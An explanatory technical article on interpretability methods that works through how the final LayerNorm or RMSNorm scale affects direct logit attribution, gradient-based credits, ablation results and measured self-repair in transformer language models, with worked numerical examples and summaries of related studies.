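# Final LayerNorm rescaling in direct logit attribution and in transformer self-repair

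## Background: how a residual stream becomes a logit, and what ablation measures

A transformer language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field often want to know how much one part of a network contributes to one logit, and they have two common ways to measure it. In direct logit attribution, they split the logit into a sum with one term for each part. In an ablation experiment, they replace the part's output with something uninformative, run the rest of the network and record how far the logit falls.

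Direct logit attribution and ablation often disagree. After an ablation, the logit tends to fall by less than the attribution predicts, as if the rest of the network had compensated for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Some of it comes from later parts of the network whose outputs change, and some comes from the final LayerNorm. Just before the transformer computes its logits, this step divides the final residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length, which changes when a component is removed. Direct logit attribution usually holds that number fixed, while an ablation run recomputes it.

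### The residual stream

At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. It starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the token at that position. Each layer then takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back in. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which consist of individual neurons) work on one position at a time.

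Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) also splits an attention layer's output by head. The heads run in parallel, and the usual description stacks their results and multiplies the stack by a single output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of one vector per head. An MLP layer's output is also a sum, in which each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation.

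Anything that adds a vector to the residual stream counts as a component: the embedding, a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. For any split that counts nothing twice, the last residual stream r is

r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where each c is the output of one component.

### From the last residual stream to a logit

The model does not read logits straight off r. It first applies the final normalisation, which in most models is either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. With H for the number of entries in r, LayerNorm is

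LayerNorm(r) = γ ⊙ (r − μ)/S + β, with S = √( (1/H) Σ (rₕ − μ)² + ε )

Here μ is the mean of the entries of r, and LayerNorm centres r by subtracting μ from each entry. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, the scale S equals the length of the centred residual stream divided by √H.

RMSNorm, the version in the Llama models, drops the centring and the bias:

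RMSNorm(r) = γ ⊙ r/S, with S = √( (1/H) Σ rₕ² )

After normalisation, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row, u, with the normalised vector.

Most of LayerNorm turns out to be harmless for anyone who wants to split a logit into parts. Centring removes whatever part of r points along the vector of all ones, and that is a fixed linear projection. The gain multiplies each entry by a fixed number, which one can just as well do to u in advance. The bias adds a fixed vector, and its dot product with u is a fixed number. One can therefore move all three into the neighbouring weights without changing the output of the model, a step that practitioners call folding. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability work, folds the weights by default when it loads a model, and its notes,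 *further comments*, go through the algebra line by line. For a single token the result is

logit = (w·r)/S + b

The vector w is the token's unembedding direction, which is γ ⊙ u minus the mean of its entries. The number b is the folded bias, u·β, plus the unembedding's own bias if the model has one. RMSNorm has no centring and no β, so w is γ ⊙ u and the u·β term drops out of b.

In this formula, b does not depend on r or S, so if S shrinks, the term (w·r)/S grows in proportion while b stays the same. The division by S is the only step that folding cannot remove, because S is a function of r. For example, a residual stream with the four entries 3, 1, −1 and −3 has mean zero and S = √5 (about 2.24), so the normalised vector is roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34. Doubling every entry also doubles S, so the normalised vector stays the same, whereas a linear map would double its output. Baroni,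 Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, stress that this matters for interpretability because, through the scale, each component's effect on the output depends on all the others.

Transformers also normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer. These normalisations fold in the same way, and their scales affect what later components compute. S refers only to the final normalisation, which comes between the finished sum and the logits.

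### Why researchers centre the logits

The model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant k to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by eᵏ, which cancels. So a component could raise every logit by 3 without changing the probabilities, but its attribution score on any single logit would be 3.

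The usual remedy is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) both use logits centred this way. Subtracting the average row from each row of the unembedding matrix gives the same result, and the centring function in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module does this. A positive change in a centred logit then means that the token's logit has risen relative to the average logit.

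Centring removes a constant added to every logit, but not a change in the logits' scale. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of about 67%. Adding 5 to each logit leaves that probability unchanged, while doubling each logit raises it to about 87%. A change in S multiplies the w·r part of every logit by the same factor, so its effect remains after centring and shows up in the model's predictions.

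### Direct effect, total effect and three kinds of ablation

McGrath and colleagues use the language of causal inference to distinguish two effects of a component. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change that comes only through the direct path from the component to the output, with every other component held at its value from the unmodified run.

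Since r is a sum, we can calculate a component's direct effect without running the model again. A component with output c contributes (w·c)/S to the logit, where S is the frozen scale from the unmodified run. This is its term in direct logit attribution, which we call the frozen direct effect (DE). Baroni and colleagues instead subtract c from the last residual stream, recalculate the scale from what remains, and take the logit before the subtraction minus the logit after it. We call this result the recomputed direct effect. Neither calculation changes any other component, so any difference between the two results comes from the scale.

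Direct and total effects can differ greatly. An early layer may add almost nothing along w and still matter a great deal, because later layers build on its output. McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, using prompts that ask for a fact. For most prompts and layers, they found that ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. This is unexpected, because ablation removes what the layer wrote towards the logit and may also disrupt later computation that depends on it.

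An ablation also needs a replacement value, and there are three standard choices:

- **Zero ablation** puts a vector of zeros in place of the component's output.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average output over some set of texts.
- **Resample ablation** puts in the output that the component produced on a different, usually unrelated, text.

None of these ablations is a neutral way to turn a component off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing in the model makes a zero output a baseline. Resample ablation keeps the component's output within the range that real texts produce, but the result depends on which text is drawn. McGrath and colleagues therefore drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts, and found substantial variation from one replacement to the next.

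In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a common scale for interventions, where 1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal that belongs to the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation fall at different points on this scale for different prompts, so two experiments that both "remove" a component may remove quite different amounts of its contribution.

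### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda define the self-repair that follows the ablation of a head as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the logit of the correct next token after the ablation minus its logit before. ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect, measured with the frozen scale. Under zero ablation, the head's new direct effect is zero, so ΔDE = −DE. Under resample ablation, the head's new output comes from an unrelated text and typically contributes little to the correct token's logit, so ΔDE is close to −DE for most heads.

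In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. If nothing compensates, removing the head should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or three fifths of the head's direct effect.

A head that pushes the correct token's logit down has a negative direct effect, and we expect its repair to be negative too. If the direct effect is positive but the formula gives a negative value, the logit fell by more than the head had directly contributed. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. The value can also exceed the original direct effect, in which case the correct token's logit rises when the head is ablated.

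The formula measures the difference between two numbers but does not identify its cause. One possible cause is a change in S. Another is backup heads, whose contribution grows when another head that does the same job is ablated. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes them in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must supply the correct one of two names. A third possible cause is late MLP neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier component's signal and stop doing so once the signal is gone.

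These other causes can be large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three heads that mainly write the correct name in the GPT-2 small task. The model's margin for the right name over the wrong one was originally 2.57 and changed by only 0.28. They trace the compensation to eight backup heads. Rushing and Nanda give an example of how the cancelling neurons work. If a component adds x to a logit and a later neuron reacts to it by subtracting 0.7x, removing the component also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by 0.3x, although the direct effect was x, without any other component compensating for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues think that most compensation happens this way, with ablation merely removing a fixed opposing effect that was already present in the intact model.

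### Parallel and sequential blocks

To see what the scale does alone, one wants a component with nothing after it except the final normalisation. Whether an attention head can be such a component depends on how the model arranges its blocks, each of which pairs an attention layer with an MLP layer. GPT-2 runs the two in sequence. With x for the residual stream that enters the block:

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))
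output = y + MLP(Norm(y))

The MLP layer's input, y, already includes the outputs of the heads in the same block. Even a head in the last block of GPT-2 therefore has an MLP layer downstream of it, whose neurons can respond when the head is ablated.

Other models run the two layers in parallel, an arrangement that engineers adopted mainly because it speeds up training. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the formula as

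output = x + Attention(Norm₁(x)) + MLP(Norm₂(x))

Now both layers read the same x, and neither sees what the other adds in that block. The models in the *Pythia* (2023) suite, a family that its developers built for research, use this design. In Pythia the output of a last-layer head goes into the final sum and from there through the final normalisation to the logits. There is no later head to act as a backup and no later neuron to stop cancelling. (In GPT-2 the last MLP layer is in the same position, but its heads are not.)

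That makes last-layer heads in Pythia a clean test. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training text. For many heads, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. Some of those heads were in the last layer, where only a change in S can explain the difference.

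## What direct logit attribution computes when the scale is frozen

The self-repair formula uses a head's direct effect calculated with S held constant. Other treatments of S give different values, sometimes with the opposite sign.

### The procedure

Direct logit attribution needs one ordinary run of the model, with no ablation. For a chosen token at a chosen position, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the text. Store the output of every component at that position, together with the scale S of the final normalisation.
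2. Divide each stored output by S.
3. Take the dot product of each result with w, the token's unembedding direction.

A component with output c thus gets the frozen direct effect (w·c)/S. Suppose S is 20 and r is the sum of three components whose dot products with w are 30, 50 and −20. Their frozen direct effects are 1.5, 2.5 and −1, which add up to 3. If b is 0.2, the model's logit for the token is 3.2.

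Centring needs no step of its own, because w already allows for it.

The list of components must be complete, or the sum will not equal the logit. In many models, attention and MLP layers add a fixed bias vector along with the output they compute. When we split an attention layer into heads, this vector belongs to no single head but is still part of r, so it needs its own entry. The constant b is not on the list because no component wrote it to the residual stream.

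The same steps give a component's contribution to the gap between two tokens' logits. Because both logits have the same S, one only has to replace w with the difference between the two unembedding directions. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) base their whole study, *Surrogate Fidelity*, on this gap. The gap equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, since the softmax's normalising constant cancels, so they can measure it even in commercial models that reveal only a few log-probabilities.

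A head's output can be split further into a sum of vectors, one for each position it reads from, and each vector has its own projection on w. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses such a split to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text where the answer need not appear word for word. In the paper's example, a head reads from "Eiffel Tower" and writes towards the name "Yuki". The projection is needed to identify the token the head promotes, because the attention pattern only shows where the head reads.

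### Why researchers freeze the scale

With S fixed, the step from r to the logit is linear (apart from the constant b), so the frozen direct effects add up exactly:

(w·c₁)/S + (w·c₂)/S + … + (w·cₙ)/S = (w·r)/S = logit − b

This holds however large the components are and however they are grouped. An attention layer's frozen direct effect is the sum of its heads' effects (plus that of its bias vector), and an MLP layer's is the sum of its neurons' effects. A researcher can therefore report, for example, that the heads contribute 4 to a logit of 6 and the rest of the model contributes the other 2.

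If S is recomputed after each removal, taking out one component changes the denominator for all the others, so the effects of removing two components one at a time generally do not add up to the effect of removing both. The main reason to freeze S is to keep these effects additive. Freezing saves little computation, because anyone who has stored the component outputs can recompute S for each removal without running the model again.

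The frozen direct effect measures each component against a baseline of zero. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every text, and that vector points along w, the head has a large direct effect every time, even though it does nothing to distinguish one text from another. Using each component's average output c̄ as the baseline instead gives w·(c − c̄)/S. These terms add up to w·(r − r̄)/S, where r̄ is the average residual stream and S still comes from the current text.

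The practice of freezing the LayerNorm scale grew out of the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues. In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) credits direct logit attribution to that framework and to TransformerLens, which made it a standard tool. Nguyen also lists its treatment of LayerNorm as "frozen" in a comparison of attribution methods. Rushing and Nanda followed the practice in 2024, and in 2025 Baroni and colleagues measured how much direct effects in GPT-2 differ when the scale is frozen rather than recomputed.

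Some 2026 papers leave out the scale. Chlenski and colleagues define each direct logit attribution term as a layer's output projected on the readout direction, without dividing by S. Gema and colleagues also omit the division when they score heads. The terms then add up to S times the logit rather than to the logit. This is harmless as long as one only compares components at the same position, because S is the same for all of them and dividing by it would not change their order.

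### The gradient through the normalisation

The gradient describes how the logit responds to a very small change when S can also change. Suppose we increase one component's output from c to (1 + t)c, where t is tiny, and keep the others fixed. The residual stream becomes r + tc, which changes the logit in two ways.

The numerator w·r rises by t(w·c). The length of r, which we write ‖r‖, also changes. If r̂ is the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as r, the length grows by about t(r̂·c). S is proportional to the length, so S grows by the fraction t(r̂·c)/‖r‖, and this lowers (w·r)/S by the same fraction. Putting the two changes together and dividing by t, we get

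gradient credit = (1/S)(w·c − (w·r̂)(r̂·c))

For LayerNorm the formula is the same, with r̂ as the direction of the centred residual stream.

The first term, (w·c)/S, is the frozen direct effect. We subtract (w·r̂)(r̂·c)/S from it, which is the product of the projections of w and c onto the direction of the residual stream r, divided by S. If c is perpendicular to r, scaling c slightly barely changes the length of r, so the gradient credit equals the frozen direct effect. If c points along r, increasing c only lengthens r, and the normalisation cancels that change, so the gradient credit is zero even if the frozen direct effect is half of the logit.

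Now add up the gradient credits of all the components. The terms w·c add up to w·r, and the terms r̂·c add up to r̂·r, which is ‖r‖. Hence

sum of gradient credits = (1/S)(w·r − (w·r̂)‖r‖) = 0

The two terms in the bracket are equal because r = ‖r‖r̂. Geometrically, increasing every component by the same percentage stretches r without turning it, which leaves the logit unchanged. The bias b does not depend on r, so it does not affect this. The constant ε inside S leaves a remainder of (w·r)/S times ε/S², which is negligible unless the norm of the residual stream is extremely small.

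Gradient credits always sum to zero over the whole model, so they are not shares of the logit. They still add within groups; for example, a layer's credit is the sum of its parts' credits. A positive credit means that the component turns the residual stream towards w, while the other components together turn it away.

The formula can also be used to check an approximation that Gema and colleagues use. They replace the derivative of the final normalisation with the identity matrix, which drops the division by S, the learned gain γ and the subtracted term. The models they study are from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, all of which use RMSNorm. They argue that in these models the omitted derivative multiplies every head's contribution at a given generated token by roughly the same factor, so the ranking of heads at that token would not change.

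The argument is correct for the division by S. But the gain differs across entries of the vector, and the subtracted term differs across heads because it depends on how far each head's output points along r. A head that mostly stretches the residual stream will rank too high. A head's final score is also an average over many generated tokens, so without the division by S, tokens with a longer residual stream get more weight.

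Gema and colleagues test the approximation only indirectly, by comparing it with a tuned lens. This is a linear map plus a constant, trained for each layer to predict the model's final logits from that layer's residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B, the high-scoring heads were in late layers, 35 to 60, with both methods, except for two heads in layer 11 that scored highly only with the lens. But because the lens applies the same map to every text, it can account for the average scale but not for how the scale varies from token to token.

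The ranking picks out heads that matter. In Qwen3-8B, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 top-ranked heads by replacing their query vectors, which help determine where a head reads, with averages. The model's score on a retrieval test fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the strongest attention-based method lowered it to 0.292. This is good evidence for the choice of heads, but not evidence that a head with twice the score contributes twice as much.

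### An example with two components

In a small example, the residual stream has only two entries, r = (3, 4), and the unembedding direction is w = (10, 0). Here b is zero and S is the length of r, without the factor √H, so S = 5 and the logit is 30/5 = 6. The residual stream is the sum of a component c = (1, 1) and everything else, (2, 3).

The frozen direct effects are 10/5 = 2 for c and 20/5 = 4 for the rest.

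The gradient credits use r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), so w·r̂ = 6 and r̂·c = 1.4. The credit for c is (10 − 6 × 1.4)/5 = 0.32. For the rest, r̂·(2, 3) = 3.6, and the credit is (20 − 6 × 3.6)/5 = −0.32.

To find a component's recomputed direct effect, we remove the component and calculate the scale from what remains. Without c, the residual stream is (2, 3), its length is √13, or about 3.61, and the logit is 20/3.61, or about 5.55. The recomputed direct effect of c is therefore about 0.45. Without the rest, the residual stream is (1, 1), its length is about 1.41, and the logit is about 7.07, so the rest has a recomputed direct effect of about −1.07.

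| Credit | c = (1, 1) | Rest = (2, 3) | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen direct effect | 2 | 4 | 6 | How much of the logit did this component write, at the scale of the actual run? |
| Gradient credit | +0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | How fast would the logit rise if this component's output grew slightly? |
| Recomputed direct effect | +0.45 | −1.07 | −0.62 | How much higher is the logit with this component than without it? |

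With the scale frozen, direct logit attribution assigns two thirds of the logit to the rest of the model, yet the logit would be higher without that contribution. This is because the logit is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the residual stream and w. The cosine is 0.6 for the full residual stream r, about 0.71 for c alone and about 0.55 for the rest alone. Adding c to the rest therefore turns the residual stream towards w and raises the logit, while adding the rest to c turns it away and lowers the logit.

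A component can also have a direct effect even when its frozen direct effect is zero. If we split the same r into (0, 1) and (3, 3), the component (0, 1) is perpendicular to w, so its frozen direct effect is zero. Removing it leaves (3, 3) and raises the logit by more than one point, to about 7.07, entirely by changing the scale.

The example uses a c that is 28% as long as r, which is unrealistically large for a single head or neuron, to make the differences easy to see. If we shrink c to (0.01, 0.01) and keep r the same, the removal effect and the gradient credit are both about 0.0032, while the frozen direct effect is 0.02, about six times as large. For small components, the gradient credit approximates the effect of removal, but the frozen direct effect generally does not. The ratio between the frozen direct effect and the gradient credit depends on the direction of c, not its size.

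These numbers measure different things. The frozen direct effect is suited to listing how much each component wrote towards a token, but not to predicting how the logit changes when a component is removed, even if the other components' outputs stay the same.

### Splitting a change into a direct and an indirect term

The frozen direct effect is nevertheless one part of the effect of removal, and simple algebra gives the other part. Chlenski and colleagues write it down for any change in the residual stream. With r and S for the original run, and r′ and S′ for the changed one, the logit falls by

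(w·r)/S − (w·r′)/S′ = (w·r − w·r′)/S + (w·r′)(1/S − 1/S′)

They call the first term on the right direct and the second indirect. The direct term keeps the original scale. The indirect term contains the entire effect of changing the scale from S to S′, which acts on everything left in the residual stream. When c is removed, r′ is r − c and the direct term is the frozen direct effect of c.

In the two-component example, removing c gives a direct term of 2 and an indirect term of about −1.55, which add up to 0.45. Removing the rest gives a direct term of 4 and an indirect term of about −5.07, which add up to −1.07.

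Chlenski and colleagues measured both terms in open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. The indirect term was between 6.0% and 16.2% as large as the direct term, and worked against it in about half of cases. They saw no clear trend with size among models with 3 billion parameters or more. The indirect term also varied differently in each model. For a typical pair of models, its values in one explained only about 7% of the variance of its values in the other.

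These percentages do not carry over to ablating a component, which removes a single vector from the final sum, because deleting a sentence can change the output of nearly every component at the last position. Another reason is that Chlenski and colleagues measured the gap between two answers' logits. The indirect term is proportional to w·r′, which can be small when w is the difference between two unembedding directions, even if both logits are large. The same change of scale could have a much bigger effect on a single logit.

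### Frozen denominators in the backward pass

Researchers also freeze the scale inside gradient methods. Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that the replacement comes from a chosen second prompt. It takes one run per component, so it can require a very large number of runs. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a larger relative of the model in which McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair.

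Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates the effects of all these replacements from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. Each estimate is the change in the activation times the gradient. Nanda was concerned that the estimates would be inaccurate at LayerNorm when the replacement differs a lot from the original but has a similar length, and proposed treating LayerNorm's denominators as constants in the backward pass.

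Freezing the scale in the final normalisation removes the subtracted term from the gradient formula, leaving (w·c)/S. The frozen direct effect is therefore the gradient credit that a component would have if S did not depend on it.

Whether this makes the estimate better depends on the replacement. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that does nothing except divide a vector by its length. The original vector has length 1 and lies at the point (1, 0). The replacement lies at (x, y), and the toy model's true output for it is (x, y) divided by its length. With a frozen denominator the estimate is (x, y) itself, so the error is the difference between its length and 1:

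frozen error = |√(x² + y²) − 1|

The ordinary gradient estimate keeps only the part of the change that is perpendicular to the original vector, which puts the estimate at (1, y). Its distance from the true output is

gradient error = √( 2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/√(x² + y²) )

If the replacement is (0, 1), which has the same length as the original but is at a right angle to it, the frozen estimate is exact and the gradient estimate is off by 1. If the replacement is (1.1, 0), the original made 10% longer, the gradient estimate is exact and the frozen estimate is off by 0.1. More generally, Kramár and colleagues find that freezing helps whenever the two vectors have the same length. They find that it also helps whenever the angle between them is more than 60 degrees, with some odd exceptions where x is greater than 1. If the replacement is close to the original, freezing mostly makes the estimate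 worse.

A single head or neuron changes the residual stream only a little, so they expect freezing the denominator to be generally unhelpful for almost all the activations they study. They think freezing could be useful for patching a whole residual stream, where two prompts may give vectors of similar length in quite different directions. They ran no experiments on this. They also measure error as a distance between normalised vectors, and its effect on a particular logit depends on w.

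These objections apply only when the frozen scale is used to predict what the network will do after a replacement. Frozen direct effects can still be used to divide up a logit, because that only requires them to sum correctly on the original run.

### Integrating the gradient along a path

Credits can add up even when the scale S changes with the residual stream. The method is to start from some other residual stream, move to r in many small steps, and sum the gradient credits along the way, letting S change at each step. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total equals the logit at r minus the logit at the starting point.

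However, the credits depend on the path. A straight line from zero to r is a bad choice because every point on it has the same direction and therefore the same logit, except very close to zero, where the tiny constant ε determines the scale. The whole change in the logit happens in that small region.

A more natural path builds up the residual stream as the network does, one layer's output at a time. A component's contribution then depends on the order. In the two-component example, if c comes first, the logit starts at 7.07 and the rest lowers it by 1.07. If the rest comes first, the logit starts at 5.55 and c raises it by 0.45. The component added last gets exactly its recomputed direct effect, because the final step of the path goes from r − c to r.

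*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses this path in VideoMamba, a state-space model that classifies video clips. Unlike a transformer, VideoMamba passes information along the sequence in a running state, without attention. Its blocks still add their outputs to a residual stream, which goes through an RMSNorm-type normalisation before the classifier, so the formulas above apply with a class in place of a token.

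They object to the frozen approach for the reason the gradient formula suggests. Projecting onto the classifier's fixed weights for a class reproduces the logit exactly, but it also credits parts of the video that merely stretch the residual stream. The gradient removes (w·r̂)r̂ from the readout direction w, and over the range of logits they observed, the removed vector was 32% to 44% as long as w. The remainder is still about 90% to 95% as long as w, because the two parts are perpendicular. How much credit a component loses depends on the direction of its output, so the loss need not be 32% to 44%. A block whose output points along r loses all its credit, and a block whose output is perpendicular to r loses none.

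A single gradient at the final residual stream would poorly estimate the earlier blocks' effects on the logit, because each block changes the residual stream substantially. The median block moves it by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore calculate a separate direction for each block by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the residual stream before the block to the residual stream after it. They project the block's output onto this average to get the block's credit. The credits add up to the final logit minus the logit of the initial embedding, with a median relative error of less than one in a million. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the final gradient is 0.9997 for the last block and 0.938 for the first.

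With the final gradient alone, the block credits recovered only 24% to 35% of the "plain sum". This is consistent with gradient credits adding up to zero, because the total for the blocks leaves out the initial embedding, whose gradient credit cancels theirs.

Their experiments allow a direct comparison of the three directions. They ranked the regions of each clip by credit, then restored or deleted the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the prediction came back or disappeared. A higher score means the ranking found what the model relies on. The scores below are for rankings over space and time together, on 2,000 clips from each of two datasets.

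| Direction | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier weights | 0.373 | 0.414 |
| Gradient at the final residual stream | 0.384 | 0.439 |
| Gradient averaged over each block's path | 0.390 | 0.452 |

Letting the scale change helps here, but only modestly. When Trędowicz and colleagues ranked only whole frames on Something-Something v2, the fixed weights did very slightly better than the path average, at 0.156 against 0.154. They also tuned their method's other settings while using the path average, which may have favoured it.

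A test on clips of pure noise shows the difference between the two gradients more clearly. These clips have no meaningful frames, so a frame's score should not depend on its position. On Something-Something v2, the correlation between score and position was +0.07 with the path average, about the same as for random scores, and −0.30 with the final gradient. On Kinetics-400 both versions were biased, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.40 respectively.

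Nguyen applies the same idea to language models and extends it through the softmax, so the credits add up to a change in a token's probability. No frozen attribution can do this, because the softmax is not linear. The path starts at the average residual stream over all positions in the text and passes through the residual streams at a chosen set of layers.

The integral over each stretch of the path equals the difference between the values at its two ends, so Nguyen needs no gradients. Nguyen applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after a given layer, reads off the token's probability, and subtracts the probability at the previous chosen layer. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. The stretch up to layer 12 contributes 0.959 to the probability of the word "capital" in its answer. Layer 14 subtracts 0.081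 and layer 15 adds 0.080.

These credits depend on which layers one chooses, because each chosen layer also receives the credit of any skipped layers just before it. The method also gives only one number per layer. Heads in the same layer write to the residual stream together, so there is no natural order in which to add them. With an averaged gradient, like the one in READ, one can credit each head separately by projecting its output onto the gradient.

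Nguyen has verified that the credits add up, both on an isolated normalisation and unembedding and on one real model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Nguyen also proposes ablation tests of whether the credits identify the layers that matter, but reports no results. For readers who want a layer's total causal effect, Nguyen mistakenly recommends direct logit attribution instead. With the scale frozen, direct logit attribution leaves out everything the layer contributes through later layers, as well as its influence on the final scale.

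## How a change of scale produces apparent self-repair

When a researcher ablates a last-layer attention head in a parallel model such as Pythia, only the final LayerNorm scale can change in response. A short derivation gives the exact difference between the resulting change in the logit and the change in the head's frozen-scale direct effect.

### The two-term formula

Let c be the head's output and c′ the output that replaces it. The ablation changes the last residual stream from r to r′ = r + c′ − c, and the scale from S to S′. The logit is (w·r)/S + b before the ablation and (w·r′)/S′ + b after it. Subtracting the first from the second removes b:

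Δlogit = (w·r′)/S′ − (w·r)/S

Writing r′ out in full gives

Δlogit = (w·r)/S′ − (w·r)/S + w·(c′ − c)/S′

Frozen direct effects have S in the denominator, not S′. We can bring S in by multiplying and dividing by it:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·(w·r)/S + (S/S′)·w·(c′ − c)/S

Here (w·r)/S is the original logit without its constant b. We call it the scale-dependent logit. The last fraction, w·(c′ − c)/S, is the change in the head's frozen direct effect, ΔDE. So

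Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·(logit − b) + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Rushing and Nanda derive this formula without the constant b, so their first term contains the full logit. Their version is exact when b is zero, as in an RMSNorm model whose unembedding has no bias. In a LayerNorm model, b is generally not zero. If b contributes 3 to a logit of 15, only the remaining 12 changes with the scale.

The first term is the effect of the new scale on the pre-ablation logit. It covers the output of every component, including the many that the researcher did not ablate. The second term is the change in the head's contribution, measured at the new scale. If S′ equals S, the first term is zero and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE.

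The formula holds for changes of any size, as long as S′ is calculated from the modified residual stream. S′ is usually smaller than S because a head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream.

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, so for this head it equals

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)·(logit − b + ΔDE)

The second bracket is the scale-dependent logit that would remain after the ablation if the scale stayed at S. For a last-layer head in a parallel model, the rescaling term therefore equals the total measured self-repair.

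### A head with a direct effect of 0.5

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, b is zero, and the head's frozen direct effect on that token is 0.5. The replacement output has no direct effect, so ΔDE is −0.5. Suppose also that the ablation shrinks the scale by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair formula gives −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29. The model appears to have recovered more than half of the head's direct effect, although no other component changed its output. The other components contributed 14.5 to the original logit of 15. Their contribution rises to 14.79 because the final LayerNorm now divides by a smaller number.

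A scale change of only 2% can produce apparent self-repair because it rescales the whole logit, while the head contributed one thirtieth of it.

The rescaling can also mislead a researcher who looks at the components one by one. In direct logit attribution on the ablated model with the new scale S′, every remaining component's term is 2% larger than before. A head that contributed 3 now contributes 3.06, so it looks like a weak backup head.

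Gong and colleagues checked whether rescaling had affected their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small. They recorded the denominator of every LayerNorm in the intact model and reused these values in the ablated runs. They scored the search by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Fixing the denominators raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had not caused the backup heads' growth. It had made other heads grow too, which made the backup heads harder to distinguish. Because Gong and colleagues froze all the LayerNorms together, the test does not show how much of this effect came from the final one.

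### The break-even point

With a smaller direct effect, the same change of scale can more than make up for the loss of the head. To find the point where the two cancel, set Δlogit to zero and assume again that the replacement has no direct effect:

break-even DE = (1 − S′/S)·(logit − b)

With S/S′ = 1.02 and a logit of 15, the threshold is 0.0196 × 15, or about 0.29. If a head's direct effect is positive but below this threshold, ablating the head raises the logit of the token it was promoting.

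The scale-dependent logit is w·r divided by S. Ablating the head reduces both, and if S shrinks by a larger percentage than w·r, the logit rises. In the example, S shrinks by 1.96%, so removing the head lowers the scale-dependent logit only if the head supplied more than 1.96% of it. Similarly, the gradient credit for a very small component is positive if the component's share of the logit is larger than the component's share of the residual stream's length.

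The table keeps the logit at 15 and S/S′ at 1.02 and varies only the head's direct effect.

| Frozen direct effect | Change in the logit | Measured self-repair | Self-repair as a share of the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.20 | 0.30 | 298% |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 1 | −0.72 | 0.28 | 28% |
| 4 | −3.78 | 0.22 | 6% |

The measured self-repair barely changes from row to row, because it depends mostly on the size of the logit, but as a share of the direct effect it falls from 298% to 6%. Rushing and Nanda say that a direct effect above 1 is often significant and that values as high as 4 are rare, so the upper rows apply to most heads on most tokens. In a real model, S/S′ also differs between heads and tokens, and a head that writes a longer vector may change the scale by more than 2%.

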